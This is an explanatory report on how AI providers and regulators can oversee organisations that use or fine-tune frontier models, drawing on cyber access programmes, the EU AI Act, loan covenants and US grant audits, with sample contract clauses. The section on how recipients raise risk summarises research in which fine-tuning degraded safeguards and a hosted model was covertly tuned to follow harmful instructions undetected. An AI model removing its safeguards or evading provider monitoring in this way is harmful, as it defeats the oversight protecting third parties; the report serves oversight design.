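# Audited reporting and joint monitoring of organisations that fine-tune or deploy frontier AI models

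## Who gets access to frontier models, and what the provider can see

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A handful of companies build them, and far more organisations use them, including banks, hospitals, software firms, consultancies and government agencies. The provider is the company that built a model and grants access to it. A recipient is an organisation that gets access in order to deploy the model, use it in its own work or fine-tune it. Fine-tuning means training a model further on new data, which changes how it behaves. Many recipients also have onward users, who are clients, contractors or affiliates that reach the model, or only its output, through them.

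When a provider lets another organisation use its model, the recipient knows what it does with the model, but the provider knows only what passes through its own systems and what the recipient chooses to tell it. Lenders and grant-makers face a similar problem. If things go badly, much of the harm falls on people outside the arrangement, such as the patients of a hospital that someone hacks with the model's help. The provider earns money from access and the recipient wants to keep it, so both can benefit when the provider doesn't ask how the model is used. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that an organisation which modifies someone else's model also has only partial knowledge of how the builder made it, and may degrade its safeguards without noticing.

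Three instruments from older fields could narrow the gap, whether the overseer is the provider or a public authority.

- An audited statement is a periodic written account by the recipient that an independent auditor has tested and given an opinion on. A hospital group might report once a year which departments used the model and for what, after an audit firm had checked a sample of the entries against the hospital's own records.
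- A reporting covenant is a contractual promise to supply stated information at stated times or after stated events. A security firm might promise to tell the provider within three days if an employee turns the model on a system that the firm had no permission to test.
- A joint committee is a standing body with members from provider and recipient, sometimes with outsiders, that reviews reports and may take decisions. A bank and a provider might each send three people to a quarterly meeting that goes through recent incidents and decides whether another team gets access.

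### Two access programmes

The best-documented cases come from cybersecurity, where the skills used to find and fix flaws can also be used to break in. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, announced a restricted programme, described in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It gave access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners were to find and fix vulnerabilities in widely used software before attackers had equally capable models. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public. In May it explained that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of such models.

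Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 more from over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. This estimate covers attacks on partners, not misuse by them. But if a partner let a list of unpatched flaws leak, most of the harm would fall on people who had never dealt with Anthropic.

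Most of what is known about the Glasswing partners' results comes from the partners themselves, since Anthropic had to ask them what they had found. They found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That figure comes from a survey of a limited group of partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older scheme for vetted security teams to form the Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. Glasswing's members move into the top tier, for which Anthropic vets applicants together with the US government.

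OpenAI launched Daybreak, its counterpart to Glasswing, the same year to let verified defenders in companies and public bodies use advanced models for authorised security work. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported thousands of users across 2,000 approved "organizations and workspaces" by 3 September. One organisation may have several workspaces, so the number of distinct recipients could be much lower, and the figure is not directly comparable with Glasswing's. It was likely to grow, as OpenAI had committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it aimed to see used within six months. When OpenAI offered Daybreak customers a newer cyber model in November, it again put participation only at "thousands" of security professionals, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

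Daybreak has two levels, Blue for common defensive work and Red for more sensitive work with specially trained models. OpenAI reports that its general model complied with 1.5% of a set of requests typical of professional defenders, and with 2.0% under Blue access, while the August Red model completed 95.0%. TechRadar could not verify these figures (*OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). When a model refuses so few requests, safety depends much more on who holds the account and what they do with it.

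### Routes of access

How much a provider can find out for itself depends first on where the model runs. With hosted access, the model runs on servers that the provider or its cloud partner controls. The provider can instead hand over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can then run the model without the provider. The table lists six access routes, ordered roughly from most to least visibility for the provider.

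| Route | What the provider can observe | What it can change | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted use | Prompts, outputs, account and time, for as long as it keeps them | The model, its safeguards, usage limits | Any account, at once |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The same, plus the training data and the resulting model | Which data it accepts; the checks around the tuned model | The tuned model and the account |
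| Resale through a cloud platform | What the platform passes on | The model it supplies, and safeguards as far as the platform supports them | Its supply to the platform; single customers, often with the platform's help |
| Hosted use with logs held by the customer | Traffic as automated checks scan it; the stored record only if the customer shares it | The same as in hosted use | Any account, though on thinner evidence |
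| Weights on the recipient's own servers | Nothing, unless the recipient reports it | Later versions only | Nothing by technical means; it can end the licence and sue |
| Openly published weights | Public traces, such as modified copies that people post | Later releases only | Nothing |

The order is only rough, because a hosted customer can be harder to monitor than a cloud customer if it has zero data retention, meaning that the provider does not keep its prompts and outputs. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires retention so that the company can watch for misuse. However, organisations that already have an exemption from retention for Anthropic's most capable models may use the programme for internal work with nothing kept.

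Hosting also lets a provider restrict access without anyone else's cooperation. Anthropic allows up to 75 approved users in its middle tier and 25 in its top tier. If an organisation using the Claude Console, Anthropic's interface for developers, exceeds its limit, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

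A provider may be able to see everything in principle without having looked at it. NATO alone has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* (a token is a chunk of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word). Reading one such month's tokens at 250 words a minute would take over 90,000 people a month of full-time work. The raw count probably includes a lot of text that the model rereads at each step, so there is less distinct material, but no provider will read it all, so software has to select what people examine.

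When a provider sells through a cloud company, what the provider can see also depends on that company. Amazon's Bedrock platform did not yet support human review of automated safety flags when Anthropic set out its rules in late 2026. Because the programme requires such review by default, Anthropic opened it on Bedrock only to organisations with a retention exemption, meaning those whose records it had already agreed not to keep. On Google's Agent Platform, organisations must turn on data sharing with Anthropic themselves, separately for each model and location. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store their data in cloud infrastructure that they control, though this option was not yet generally available.

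On any of these routes, the customer with access may also serve clients of its own. OpenAI allows approved security companies to build Daybreak models into products and services for their clients, and more than 35 of these were listed by September. Anthropic is stricter and approves each offering separately. A consultancy can apply if its staff use Claude and give the customer finished, reviewed work. A firm with a defensive product can also apply if its customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output, and if data retention is on. Products in which customers write their own prompts were not yet eligible. In all these cases, the provider's records show the approved company's account, and what they contain about the client depends on what that company sends.

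Once the weights leave the provider's control, hardly any of these oversight methods work. Glasswing's partners reach the model through Anthropic's own interface or one of three cloud platforms, which keeps the weights off their machines. When a recipient runs a licensed copy on its own servers, the provider depends on it to report what the contract requires. With openly published weights, the provider lacks even those reports, since it may never learn who has a copy. The Hugging Face Hub, a website where people share models, reportedly held over 900,000 of them when Williams and colleagues wrote, many apparently modified versions of existing ones. However, they note that a developer who has the weights may be better placed to find and reduce the risks of its own changes than one who can only fine-tune through a hosted service.

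### How a recipient can raise the risk

Williams and colleagues study "downstream developers", meaning anyone, from individuals to multinationals, who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model that someone else built. Their main finding is that these developers can raise risk in two ways, by making the model more capable or by weakening its builder's safety features. Either can happen on purpose or by accident. A company might improve a model for a legitimate task and find that the same improvement helps someone do harm.

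Accidental damage to a model's safeguards is harder for a reporting scheme to deal with than deliberate removal. One study found that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets could degrade safeguards, both in open models and in models available only through a hosted service. In another, researchers covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through the hosted service so that it would act on harmful instructions, which means that a provider can hold both the training data and the tuned model and still miss what has changed. An honest recipient may therefore report its intentions accurately but omit the damage to the safeguards because it never tested for it.

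Improving a finished model's capabilities is cheap too. Williams and colleagues draw on 2023 work by Davidson and others, which measured such improvements by the extra training compute that would have produced the same gain. Most of the techniques improved models as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many as much as a more than twentyfold increase, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. All these experiments used models that are now several generations old, and providers have since worked on sturdier safeguards, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

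Williams and colleagues concede that verifiable cases of a modified model causing concrete harm are "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to trace a harm back to a modification. That explanation is plausible, but such cases would also be scarce if the harm were simply rare. For now, the case for overseeing recipients rests on what researchers have shown to be possible and on how much damage a single failure could do, rather than on many documented failures.

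### Four facts an overseer wants

An overseer, whether the provider or a public authority, wants to know who used the model, for what, how the recipient modified it, and what went wrong. Hosted access provides more information about some of these than others, and access through weights provides none.

A log records the account and time of each prompt, but not who was using the account. In Anthropic's two upper tiers, the recipient's own administrator can add users without a new application, but is only allowed to add people from the team named in the original one. Anthropic largely trusts the administrator to follow this rule.

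A user's purpose is harder to see, because a request to probe a login page for weaknesses looks the same whether or not the page's owner asked for the test. Anthropic therefore wants in-house red teams (staff who attack their own employer's systems to find weaknesses) to confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance. This confirmation is only the recipient's word, but an auditor could compare the authorisations in the recipient's files with the tests that took place.

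A provider knows about any fine-tuning that it runs on its own servers. It sees much less of the software that a recipient builds around a model to give it tools, memory or a plan of work, which Williams and colleagues also count as modification. In Glasswing and Daybreak, the provider itself has made the most consequential changes, by loosening safeguards or training a special model, so the remaining questions for recipients are mostly about this surrounding software. Anthropic has also supplied some of that software to customers' security teams on request.

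Incidents are what a provider is least likely to discover on its own. An intrusion into the wrong system or a leaked list of flaws happens on the recipient's network, or on a client's, and may leave nothing in the provider's logs that anyone would recognise as an incident. The provider then depends on the recipient to report it, but reporting puts the recipient's access at risk. The recipient therefore has a reason to keep quiet about the events the provider most needs to know about.

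## Deciding which recipients must report, and writing the duties into the contract

Recipients have reasons to keep quiet about what goes wrong, so an overseer needs a reporting duty that it can enforce. A government can set out in law which organisations must report and to whom, and a provider can do so in the contract under which it grants access.

### Who should carry the responsibility

Williams and colleagues compare three ways a government could treat organisations that modify someone else's model. It could regulate those organisations directly, make providers responsible for limiting the risks from modifications, or pass no new regulation and rely on liability law and voluntary guidance.

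Under direct regulation, an authority might require recipients to register, document their changes, test the modified model and report incidents. It could act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the provider, and it would learn a good deal about who these organisations are from registration alone. But there are thousands of them, and compliance costs fall hardest on the smallest. Some would leave the market, while others would ignore the rules and hope that nobody checks. Recipients without access to the model's weights may also struggle to check their own changes.

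Regulating providers keeps the number of regulated companies small, and many of them already monitor use, limit fine-tuning and vet customers. A law could make these practices compulsory. However, if a provider's controls failed, the authority might have no power over the recipient. A provider could also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent to do. A provider that is held responsible for other people's modifications may ban them outright or store customers' conversations for longer than it should. Most of these controls are impractical for models with openly published weights.

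Liability law lets victims sue those whose carelessness harmed them. It needs no list of regulated companies and can cover risks that nobody foresaw, but it works only after the harm. A patient whose hospital records leaked would also have to show that a particular modification to a model, made inside a company whose files the patient can't see, caused the leak. Governments can issue voluntary guidance quickly and use it to try out rules before making them binding, but careless organisations are probably the least likely to follow it.

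Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now, duties for providers once governments regulate them, and duties for recipients only if harm from modified models accumulates. Under the rules they sketch for that last stage, a recipient would be covered only if the original model was itself regulated and the recipient had either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had other reasons to believe that its changes could have created unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the provider. It would then have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or that it had dealt with it.

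This filter would miss many of the recipients in Glasswing and Daybreak, because security firms in those programmes often use the model without modifying it. It could also miss a recipient that damages safeguards without noticing. A contract can cover both cases, since a provider can make reporting a condition of access whether or not the recipient modifies the model. But this works only if the provider wants the duties and enforces them against its own customers.

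### Europe's compute test

The EU's AI Act places duties directly on some recipients. It requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. An organisation that modifies such a model can legally become a provider, but the Act doesn't specify when.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap with a test based on training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A modifier normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

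If the modifier can't know or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold depends on whether the model counts as posing "systemic risk", as the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. For those models it is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, and for other general-purpose models it is a third of 10²³. In the example above, a recipient that doesn't know the original figure would reach the threshold with a sixth of the compute it would otherwise take, so a provider that discloses its training compute makes its customers less likely to take on these duties.

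For most models, the new provider's duties cover only its changes and the data it added. If the original carried systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some concerned safety and the monitoring of models already on the market, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training summaries.

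Hardly any recipients will face such requests. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and the guidelines say that few modifications may currently meet the test. An ordinary fine-tune uses under 1% of the original training compute, far below the one-third threshold. A recipient that fine-tunes through a provider's hosted service may not count as the modifier at all, because an important factor is who controls the weights. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. A client update from the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates them to July 2026, which is probably a mistake for 2025. The Commission has said it will review them as needed, though, so a recipient near the threshold should check the current figure.

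The test is easy to apply, and a bigger training run on more data tends to change a model more, but the size of a change doesn't show how dangerous it is. Removing safeguards, for example, takes very little compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify four ways to reach frontier capability below a training-compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or spend more compute when the model runs. The last method involves no extra training to count.

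According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Hacker and Holweg (2025) would instead sort modifications by type. They treat changes to a model's standing instructions and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and heavier fine-tuning and jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) as substantial. This would catch safeguard removal that takes little compute, but someone would have to judge which fine-tuning is minor. Williams and colleagues would keep compute as one warning sign among several, perhaps starting at 10% of the threshold that brings a provider's model into regulation. With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, that would be 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of the EU line in the example above.

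### A list without published criteria

The US government has influenced access to frontier models more directly, but without published rules. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process in which developers let the government examine models for up to thirty days before release. Some approved organisations get early access. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* calls this the "trusted partner" programme and suggests that membership is in high demand among US companies. Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, complained in August that roughly 100 organisations had access and that nobody had published eligibility criteria. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) calls this industrial policy without accountability and expects it to shut out researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups.

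De Mooy accepts that parts of the process must stay secret. She notes that the US government has long published export control thresholds, such as encryption strength, while keeping its assessment methods classified. An overseer of recipients could similarly publish the criteria for each reporting tier but not which records it will check. There is a reasonable security argument for keeping some vetting criteria secret, since a hostile applicant could use them to prepare a convincing application. The argument is much weaker for reporting duties, because recipients need to know their duties in order to perform them.

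### Sorting two thousand recipients

If a provider has 2,000 recipients and a full audit costs $200,000, auditing them all every year would cost $400 million a year. The table shows a cheaper scheme, with all costs invented for illustration.

| Recipients | Check | Cost per check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the riskiest access | Full audit | $200,000 | $20 million |
| 400 with intermediate access | Limited review | $30,000 | $12 million |
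| 75 drawn at random from the other 1,500 | Random check | $10,000 | $0.75 million |
| 575 checked in all | | | $32.75 million |

The tiered scheme costs about 8% as much, but the overseer does not fully audit 1,900 recipients, and 1,425 of them go a year without any check. Each recipient in the bottom group has a 5% chance of being checked each year, or about 14% over three years.

If 15 of the 1,500 were hiding serious misuse, the random checks would have a 46% chance of missing all 15 in a given year, even if every check were certain to uncover any misuse. Doubling the checks to 150 would cut that chance to about 20% and cost another $750,000, which is less than the price of four full audits. The real chances of missing all 15 would be higher, because a $10,000 check will miss some misuse. Whether a small chance of discovery deters anyone also depends on the size of the penalty.

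The scheme also depends on putting the right recipients in the top group. Public funders often sort recipients by how much money they handle, which is easy to measure. Williams and colleagues consider company size a poor proxy for the risk of a modification. Spending on a model is probably a poor proxy too, because a three-person firm with a specially trained cyber model could do more harm than a bank that uses a chatbot to summarise emails.

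It would be better to sort recipients by what their access allows and how much of their use the provider can see. A provider might put a recipient in the top group if it holds a copy of the weights, uses a model with loosened safeguards to work on other organisations' systems, or passes access on to clients. It might then move any recipient up a group if an exemption from data retention leaves the provider without logs. The provider already has these facts, so a recipient can't get into the bottom group by understating what it does.

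### What loan contracts can teach

Lenders have long relied on reporting covenants. Once a company has borrowed money, its owners can gain at the lender's expense, for example by paying themselves large dividends or switching to a much riskier business. Clifford Smith and Jerold Warner's *On Financial Contracting* (1979) describes bond covenants that limit dividends and further borrowing, and others that require the company to supply audited accounts and an officer's certificate that it has kept its promises. Smith and Warner argued that borrowers accept such limits because lenders would otherwise charge more to cover the risk. A recipient might similarly accept reporting duties in return for wider access.

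Reports are only useful if someone checks them, and checking costs money. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), Robert Townsend modelled a case in which one side knows how well a project went and the other can find out only by paying for an audit. Suppose a project earns anything from $0 to $100, with every amount equally likely, an audit costs $5, and the lender needs to get back $35 on average after audit costs. The lender can ask for $50. If the borrower pays, the lender doesn't audit. If the borrower claims to have earned less than $50, the lender audits and takes whatever the project earned.

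Half the time, the borrower pays $50, which adds $25 to the lender's average. The other half, the lender collects $25 on average and spends $5 on the audit, leaving $20, which adds $10. The lender gets its $35 and pays for an audit in only half the cases. A borrower that earned $80 gains nothing by claiming $20, because the claim triggers an audit that reveals the other $60.

Townsend's rule doesn't carry over directly to AI. In his contract, a borrower can avoid an audit only by repaying in full, whereas a recipient of an AI model could avoid one by reporting no incidents, which requires no payment. If only reported incidents triggered audits, recipients would learn not to report them.

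A provider can fix this by attaching a drawback to favourable reports. For example, a recipient that reports only low-risk work could get access suited only to low-risk work, and it would still face random checks. Townsend noted that random audits can work better than a fixed threshold. The provider also has to commit to audits in advance. If the threat of an audit works, most reports will be honest and each audit will look like a waste of money when it falls due, so the contract should require the provider to carry out audits, not just allow it to.

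Companies often break loan covenants. In *Large-Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis* (2002), Ilia Dichev and Douglas Skinner studied covenants in private loans that set minimums for net worth and for the ratio of short-term assets to short-term debts. They found breaches in about 30% of the loans, often at companies that weren't in financial trouble, and concluded that lenders set the limits tightly to get an early warning. They also found unusually few borrowers just below the required minimum and unusually many just above it, which suggests that managers influence their figures to avoid a breach.

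Lenders use the power that a breach of a loan covenant gives them. In *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (2008), Sudheer Chava and Michael Roberts compared companies on either side of a covenant limit and found that investment fell sharply after a breach. Lenders influenced how managers ran the company by threatening to demand early repayment. The fall occurred mostly in companies where lenders had the most trouble knowing what managers were doing.

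This suggests that AI contracts should have tight triggers that lead to a review, rather than one distant limit that ends the relationship. But loan covenants rest on figures such as net worth, which lender and borrower can both calculate from a balance sheet using accounting rules that existed before the loan. Nobody has an equivalent measure of misuse. The number of incidents a recipient reports depends partly on how hard it looks, so penalising high counts would punish the recipients that monitor themselves best. Also, a lender that ignores a breach may lose its own money, whereas much of the harm from misuse falls on people outside the contract. AI covenants should therefore rest on facts that both sides can count, such as the number of accounts, the date a report arrived, or the number of tests with no authorisation on file.

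### The covenants, clause by clause

The sample clauses below are for a cybersecurity access programme. They assume the contract has attached schedules that list the approved uses, planned changes and required tests.

**Regular reports.** The contract should list the facts each report must contain, set a due date and require a signature. If it only requires a recipient to "report periodically on use of the model", the recipient could comply by sending two paragraphs of general reassurance.

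> Within 30 days after each quarter ends, the Recipient shall send the Provider a report, signed by a named officer, listing (a) every person who held an account; (b) every project on which they used the Model, and the project's purpose; (c) every fine-tuned version and every tool connected to the Model; and (d) every Incident, or a statement that the officer found none, with a description of the search.

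Part (d) requires a statement because a blank space could mean either that nothing happened or that nobody looked.

**Notice of incidents.** The usual mistake is to count the reporting deadline from when the recipient "confirms" or "determines" that an incident has occurred, since an investigation can last for months. The specimen gives the recipient 72 hours from the first suspicion. EU data protection law also gives companies 72 hours to report a personal data breach, but counts from when the company becomes aware of it.

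> The Recipient shall notify the Provider within 72 hours after any employee or contractor first has reason to suspect an Incident, and shall send a full account within 14 days. "Incident" means use of the Model on a system without its owner's authority, use by anyone outside the approved team, or disclosure of an unpatched flaw to anyone who does not need it to make a repair.

An early deadline will produce false alarms, so the first notice can be short. The contract should also state that a prompt notice is not itself a breach. Otherwise the recipient that reports promptly runs the greatest risk of losing access.

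**Notice before fine-tuning or a change of use.** Many drafts would require notice only of "material modifications" and let the recipient decide what is material. Others would cover fine-tuning but not changes to the software around the model, so a recipient could give the model control of live systems without telling anyone.

> The Recipient shall notify the Provider 14 days before it fine-tunes the Model, connects it to a new tool, or uses it for a purpose outside Schedule A. The Recipient need not give notice of retraining already described in Schedule B if it runs the tests in Schedule C on each new version and keeps the results.

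The exception for planned retraining means that a recipient that retrains weekly does not have to send a weekly notice. The exception follows the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which apply from December 2027 at the earliest. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that retraining counts as a substantial modification under those rules only if it was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment.

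According to Williams and colleagues, medicines regulators in the EU and UK let companies make minor changes to a licensed drug by notifying the regulator, but require prior approval for major changes. An AI contract should likewise state which changes need the provider's consent, and whether silence after 14 days counts as consent. The tests in Schedule C should cover the whole modified system, just as a company that alters a certified aircraft must show how the new part affects the whole plane.

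The contract should require recipients to keep records for longer than the time between audits, and this duty should continue after the contract ends. If a provider audits every two years but a recipient deletes its logs after 90 days, the audit can examine only the last 90 days of logs.

> The Recipient shall keep the following for three years, including after this agreement ends: usage logs showing account, time, prompt and output; the written authorisation for every security test; and a record of which version of the Model it used for each project.

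This clause matters most when the provider keeps no records, because the recipient's copy is then the only full one. Recipients that sought an exemption from retention because they didn't want such records to exist will resist it most. A compromise would be to keep the authorisations and a list of sessions for the full period, but the text of prompts for only a few months.

**Audit and inspection rights.** The auditor needs to test the fine-tuned model itself to find out whether it still refuses dangerous requests. Documents would not show this, so an audit clause is weak if it only lets the auditor read them at the recipient's office, once a year, on a date that suits the recipient.

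> On ten working days' notice, or two working days' notice after a Trigger, the Recipient shall give the auditor access to the records listed above, the staff who made them, and every version of the Model in use, with the means to run its own tests on each version.

Running the tests may take little computing. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* found that, for training procedures like those in the paper, a full audit of the model took minutes to hours of computing, so access was a bigger obstacle than compute. That estimate covers only testing the model, and checking what people did with it takes longer.

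A flow-down clause obliges the recipient to bind its own contractors and clients to the same duties. A common mistake is to bind only the recipient's direct contractors and clients, which leaves out subcontractors. Another is to make those bound by the clause answerable only to the recipient, which may not want to enforce the duties against a paying client.

> The Recipient shall not let an Onward User access the Model or its unreviewed output until that user has accepted the duties on incidents, records and prohibited uses, which the Provider may enforce directly. The Recipient shall keep a current list of Onward Users, and each Onward User shall keep a current list of anyone to whom it passes access.

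The list borrows from EU food law, which, according to Williams and colleagues, requires each business to know who supplied a product and who it passed the product to. If a flawed model version causes trouble, the provider can trace who has it even if no company knows the whole chain.

A contractual ban on "harmful or unlawful use" is easy to agree to, but a breach is hard to prove. Copying the provider's general usage policy into the contract can be worse. A policy that forbids writing attack code would put every penetration tester in breach immediately, and the provider could then hardly enforce it against anyone.

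> The Recipient shall not use the Model to test a system without the owner's prior written permission; shall not fine-tune the Model on the kinds of data listed in Schedule D; and shall not deploy any version that scores below the minimum in Schedule C on the Provider's safeguard tests.

The last ban depends on the test result, whatever the recipient intended, so it also covers accidental damage. Enforcing it depends on good tests, since a model can pass a fixed set of questions and still fail on others.

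Drafters often make termination the only remedy when a trigger is met. Termination is so drastic that a provider will hesitate to use it against a large customer, so a milder response to an early warning sign is more credible.

> If a report is more than ten days late, if the number of accounts exceeds the approved limit, or if a check finds a security test without an authorisation on file, the Provider shall order a limited review within 30 days, at the Recipient's expense.

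Dichev and Skinner's findings suggest that some recipients will adjust their activity to stay just within any published limit. The provider should therefore keep some checks random and include triggers based on its own records or an auditor's findings, as well as on the recipient's reports.

### Confidentiality in Glasswing

A contract can also prevent useful reporting. Anthropic's original agreements with its Glasswing partners included confidentiality terms. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, findings went to Anthropic but not to organisations outside the programme with the same vulnerabilities. Many of those organisations run the same software as the partners, so a company could have been exposed to a flaw that a partner had found but could not freely discuss.

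In May 2026, Anthropic changed the terms to let partners share findings with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public. Partners must still follow responsible disclosure norms, which include giving the software's maker reasonable time to fix a flaw and limiting details that would help an attacker. According to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*, an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that there had never been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement, and that partners had asked for the protections at the outset. Their request was understandable, since few companies want others to discuss flaws in their software.

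Neither article names a flaw that went unrepaired because of the old terms, so it is unclear whether those terms did any harm. But the contract protected the two parties that negotiated it, and the people who needed the information had no part in the negotiation. A drafter can avoid this problem by including an exception from the start.

> Nothing in this agreement prevents either party from telling a public authority, or the owner or maintainer of an affected system, about a flaw or an Incident, provided that, until a repair is available, that party withholds details that would help an attacker.

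The exception should cover incidents as well as flaws. The published accounts of the May change concern vulnerabilities and threats, but a partner that learns of another partner's misuse may also need permission to report it.

### Daybreak's terms, engagement by engagement

On 10 August 2026 OpenAI expanded the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, through which approved security firms use its cyber models on behalf of clients. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* lists sixteen partners, including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco. The partner keeps access to the model and the client receives the results, so a flow-down clause has a shorter chain of organisations to cover. The arrangement also puts the model with people who already know the client's systems.

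Safeguards vary by engagement and can include identity checks, a defined scope for testing, logging, monitoring and human oversight. The partner and its client agree on the boundaries and review the findings.

Some flexibility makes sense, because a review of source code on the client's own machines doesn't need the same controls as a simulated attack on a working hospital network. But two partners can both report full compliance while one logs every action and the other logs none, so an auditor would first have to read each engagement contract to learn what the partner had promised. The client and the partner, who agree the safeguards between them, also have commercial reasons to keep them light, since the client wants the work done quickly and the partner wants the client's business.

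OpenAI could require minimum safeguards for every engagement, such as named users, a written scope signed by the system's owner, and logs that an auditor can read, and let the partner and client add the rest. It could also require each partner's quarterly report to list the safeguards used in each engagement. The client would be an independent check, because it signed the scope and can tell an auditor whether the partner kept to it.

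## How public funders audit grant recipients, and what their audits miss

Governments dealt with organisations that pass on what they receive to clients long before AI companies did. They give money to a state, a university or a charity, which may pass some of it to others, and then need to find out how it was used. The US system is the largest and best documented. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that federal grants to state and local governments and nonprofits rose from $7 billion in 1960 to $500 billion in the 2009 budget, roughly a twelvefold increase after inflation. The government relies on the Single Audit to check on this money. It is a yearly audit that covers all the federal money an organisation spends.

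### The Single Audit, step by step

The audit rules are part of the Uniform Guidance, the US government's general rules for grants. *Subpart F—Audit Requirements*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), requires an audit of any state, local government, tribe, university or nonprofit that spends $1 million or more of federal awards in its financial year. The threshold was $750,000 for financial years that began before October 2024, according to the Federal Audit Clearinghouse's *Is my organization required to conduct a Single Audit*. Organisations below the threshold are exempt from the audit but must keep their records open to federal officials.

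Companies are exempt from the US Single Audit, however much federal money they spend. If a state passes federal money to a company, the state has to write its own compliance terms and choose how to check that the company meets them.

An organisation that needs an audit first draws up a schedule of its federal spending, listing each programme, the amount spent and the amount passed on to other organisations. If the money came through another body, the schedule also lists that body's name and the reference number it gave the award. A recipient of a frontier model could draw up a similar schedule of models, projects and onward users.

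The organisation then hires an auditor, who tests only some of the programmes on the schedule, chosen by size and risk. These must account for at least 40% of the organisation's federal spending, or 20% if it has filed clean audits on time for two years running. A large programme can count as low-risk only if an auditor tested it in at least one of the last two years.

Suppose a charity with a clean record spends $10 million on research, $6 million on housing and $4 million on school meals. The auditor tested research last year and meals the year before, and found no serious problems. Nobody has tested housing for three years, so the auditor must test it now. Housing makes up 30% of the total, which is enough coverage for the audit, so the other $14 million goes untested this year.

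For each chosen programme, the auditor tests the organisation's internal controls (routines meant to prevent mistakes and fraud), checks transactions against the rules, and gives an opinion on whether the organisation complied. An unmodified opinion is a pass, a qualified opinion is a pass with exceptions, and an adverse opinion is a fail. An auditor who can't get enough evidence issues a disclaimer, which means they give no opinion.

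Auditors list serious problems as findings, including known or likely fraud, important breaches of the rules, and "questioned costs" above $25,000, meaning spending that the auditor doubts the rules allowed. Each finding must state the rule, what the auditor found, the cause and effect, and whether the same problem appeared the year before. It also gets a reference number so that people can track it in later documents.

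For each finding, the organisation must either submit a corrective plan with a contact person and a completion date or explain why it disagrees. In later years it must report what happened to old findings, and the auditor checks whether that account is fair. But an organisation may declare that an unresolved finding needs no further action if two years have passed since it submitted the audit, the funder isn't following up, and the funder never issued a decision.

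A senior official certifies that the whole package is accurate, and it goes into a public database, the Federal Audit Clearinghouse. The funder then has to decide whether to uphold each finding and what the organisation must do about it, such as repay the money.

### Passing money on

A state or university that passes federal money to another organisation is a pass-through entity, and the organisation it pays is a subrecipient. eCFR's *Requirements for pass-through entities* requires the pass-through entity to check that the government hasn't barred the subrecipient from federal funds. The pass-through entity must also assess the risk of fraud and rule-breaking, considering the subrecipient's experience with similar awards, its past audits, and whether its staff or systems are new. The award must give the pass-through entity and auditors access to the subrecipient's records.

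Once funding begins, the pass-through entity must read the subrecipient's reports, make sure the subrecipient corrects serious problems, and decide on audit findings that concern the award. It must also verify that the subrecipient has had a Single Audit, if the rules require one. Stronger tools are mostly optional. Under the rules, site visits and specially commissioned checks "may be useful", depending on the risk, and the pass-through entity need only "consider" enforcement against a subrecipient that does not comply.

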